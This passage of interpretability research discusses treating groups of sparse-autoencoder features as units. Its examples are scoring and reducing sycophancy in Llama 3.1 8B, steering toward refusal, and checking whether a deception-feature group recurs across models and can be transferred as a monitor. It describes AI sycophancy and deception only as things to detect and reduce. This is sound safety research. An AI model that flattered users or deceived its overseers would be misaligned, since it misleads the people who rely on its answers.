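If a concept is spread over several features, one response is to treat the group as the unit. Bohacek and colleagues do this for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. They score how sycophantic an answer is by adding up the activations of features whose activations rise steadily as answers become more sycophantic. On a plot of these features, sycophantic and dismissive answers lie in different directions, with neutral ones between them. To reduce sycophancy, they either set the group's activations to zero or shift each feature by the difference between its averages on sycophantic answers and on the opposite kind. They report less sycophancy than with a system prompt, a single steering vector, or features chosen by simple contrast.

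*REINS* (2026), a study of steering models towards refusal, gives a similar reason for using groups of features. When the researchers adapted an earlier method as a baseline, they used a version that edits several features because they considered one feature too small a change for a refusal signal spread across layers. This was a design choice rather than a finding. Their reasoning fits poorly with the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, in which clamping one feature raised refusals considerably, though with side effects.

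Comparing groups of features would also correct some false reports of missing features. Suppose a small model has the broad deception feature from the example above and a large model has the five narrow ones, which together fire on the same 90 texts. If we ignore false alarms and treat each feature as on or off, the correlation between the broad feature and any one of the five over the 10,000 texts is about 0.45. A search that required a correlation of at least 0.7 would miss all five, and the feature would seem to have disappeared, even though the sum of the five has a correlation of 1 with the broad feature. The GPT-2 experiments with 96 seeds showed a similar pattern, since unstable features changed from run to run but the region they occupied recurred.

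Recurrence of a group of features is a weaker claim than recurrence of a single feature, and it becomes almost empty if researchers have enough freedom in choosing the group. If they can pick any 20 of 32,768 features using labelled examples of deception, they are close to training a linear probe, and much of the group's meaning comes from their labels. They could probably find such a group in any model whose activations carry readable information about deception. Finding a deception group in two models would then show little more than that a deception probe works in both. Linear probes can show this more easily and, for harmful intent, more accurately.

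The claim becomes more informative if researchers fix the group before they look at the second model. They could choose the features and their weights in the small model, find each feature's closest counterpart in the large model by running both on the same text, and apply the same weights there. If the claim holds, the summed score should detect deception in the large model without further fitting, and do so better than same-sized groups of random features matched in the same way. If only three of the five narrow features had counterparts, the group would catch 54 texts instead of 90, and the researchers would know which kinds of deception the transferred monitor misses. A shared dictionary would remove the need for matching, but its training also rewards features that suit both models.

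Steering a group of features isn't enough to show that its members recur, because strengthening five features at once makes a larger change than strengthening one. If the five directions are at right angles and each contributes a change of length 1, the total change has a length of about 2.2. A comparison with single features would have to hold the total length constant.
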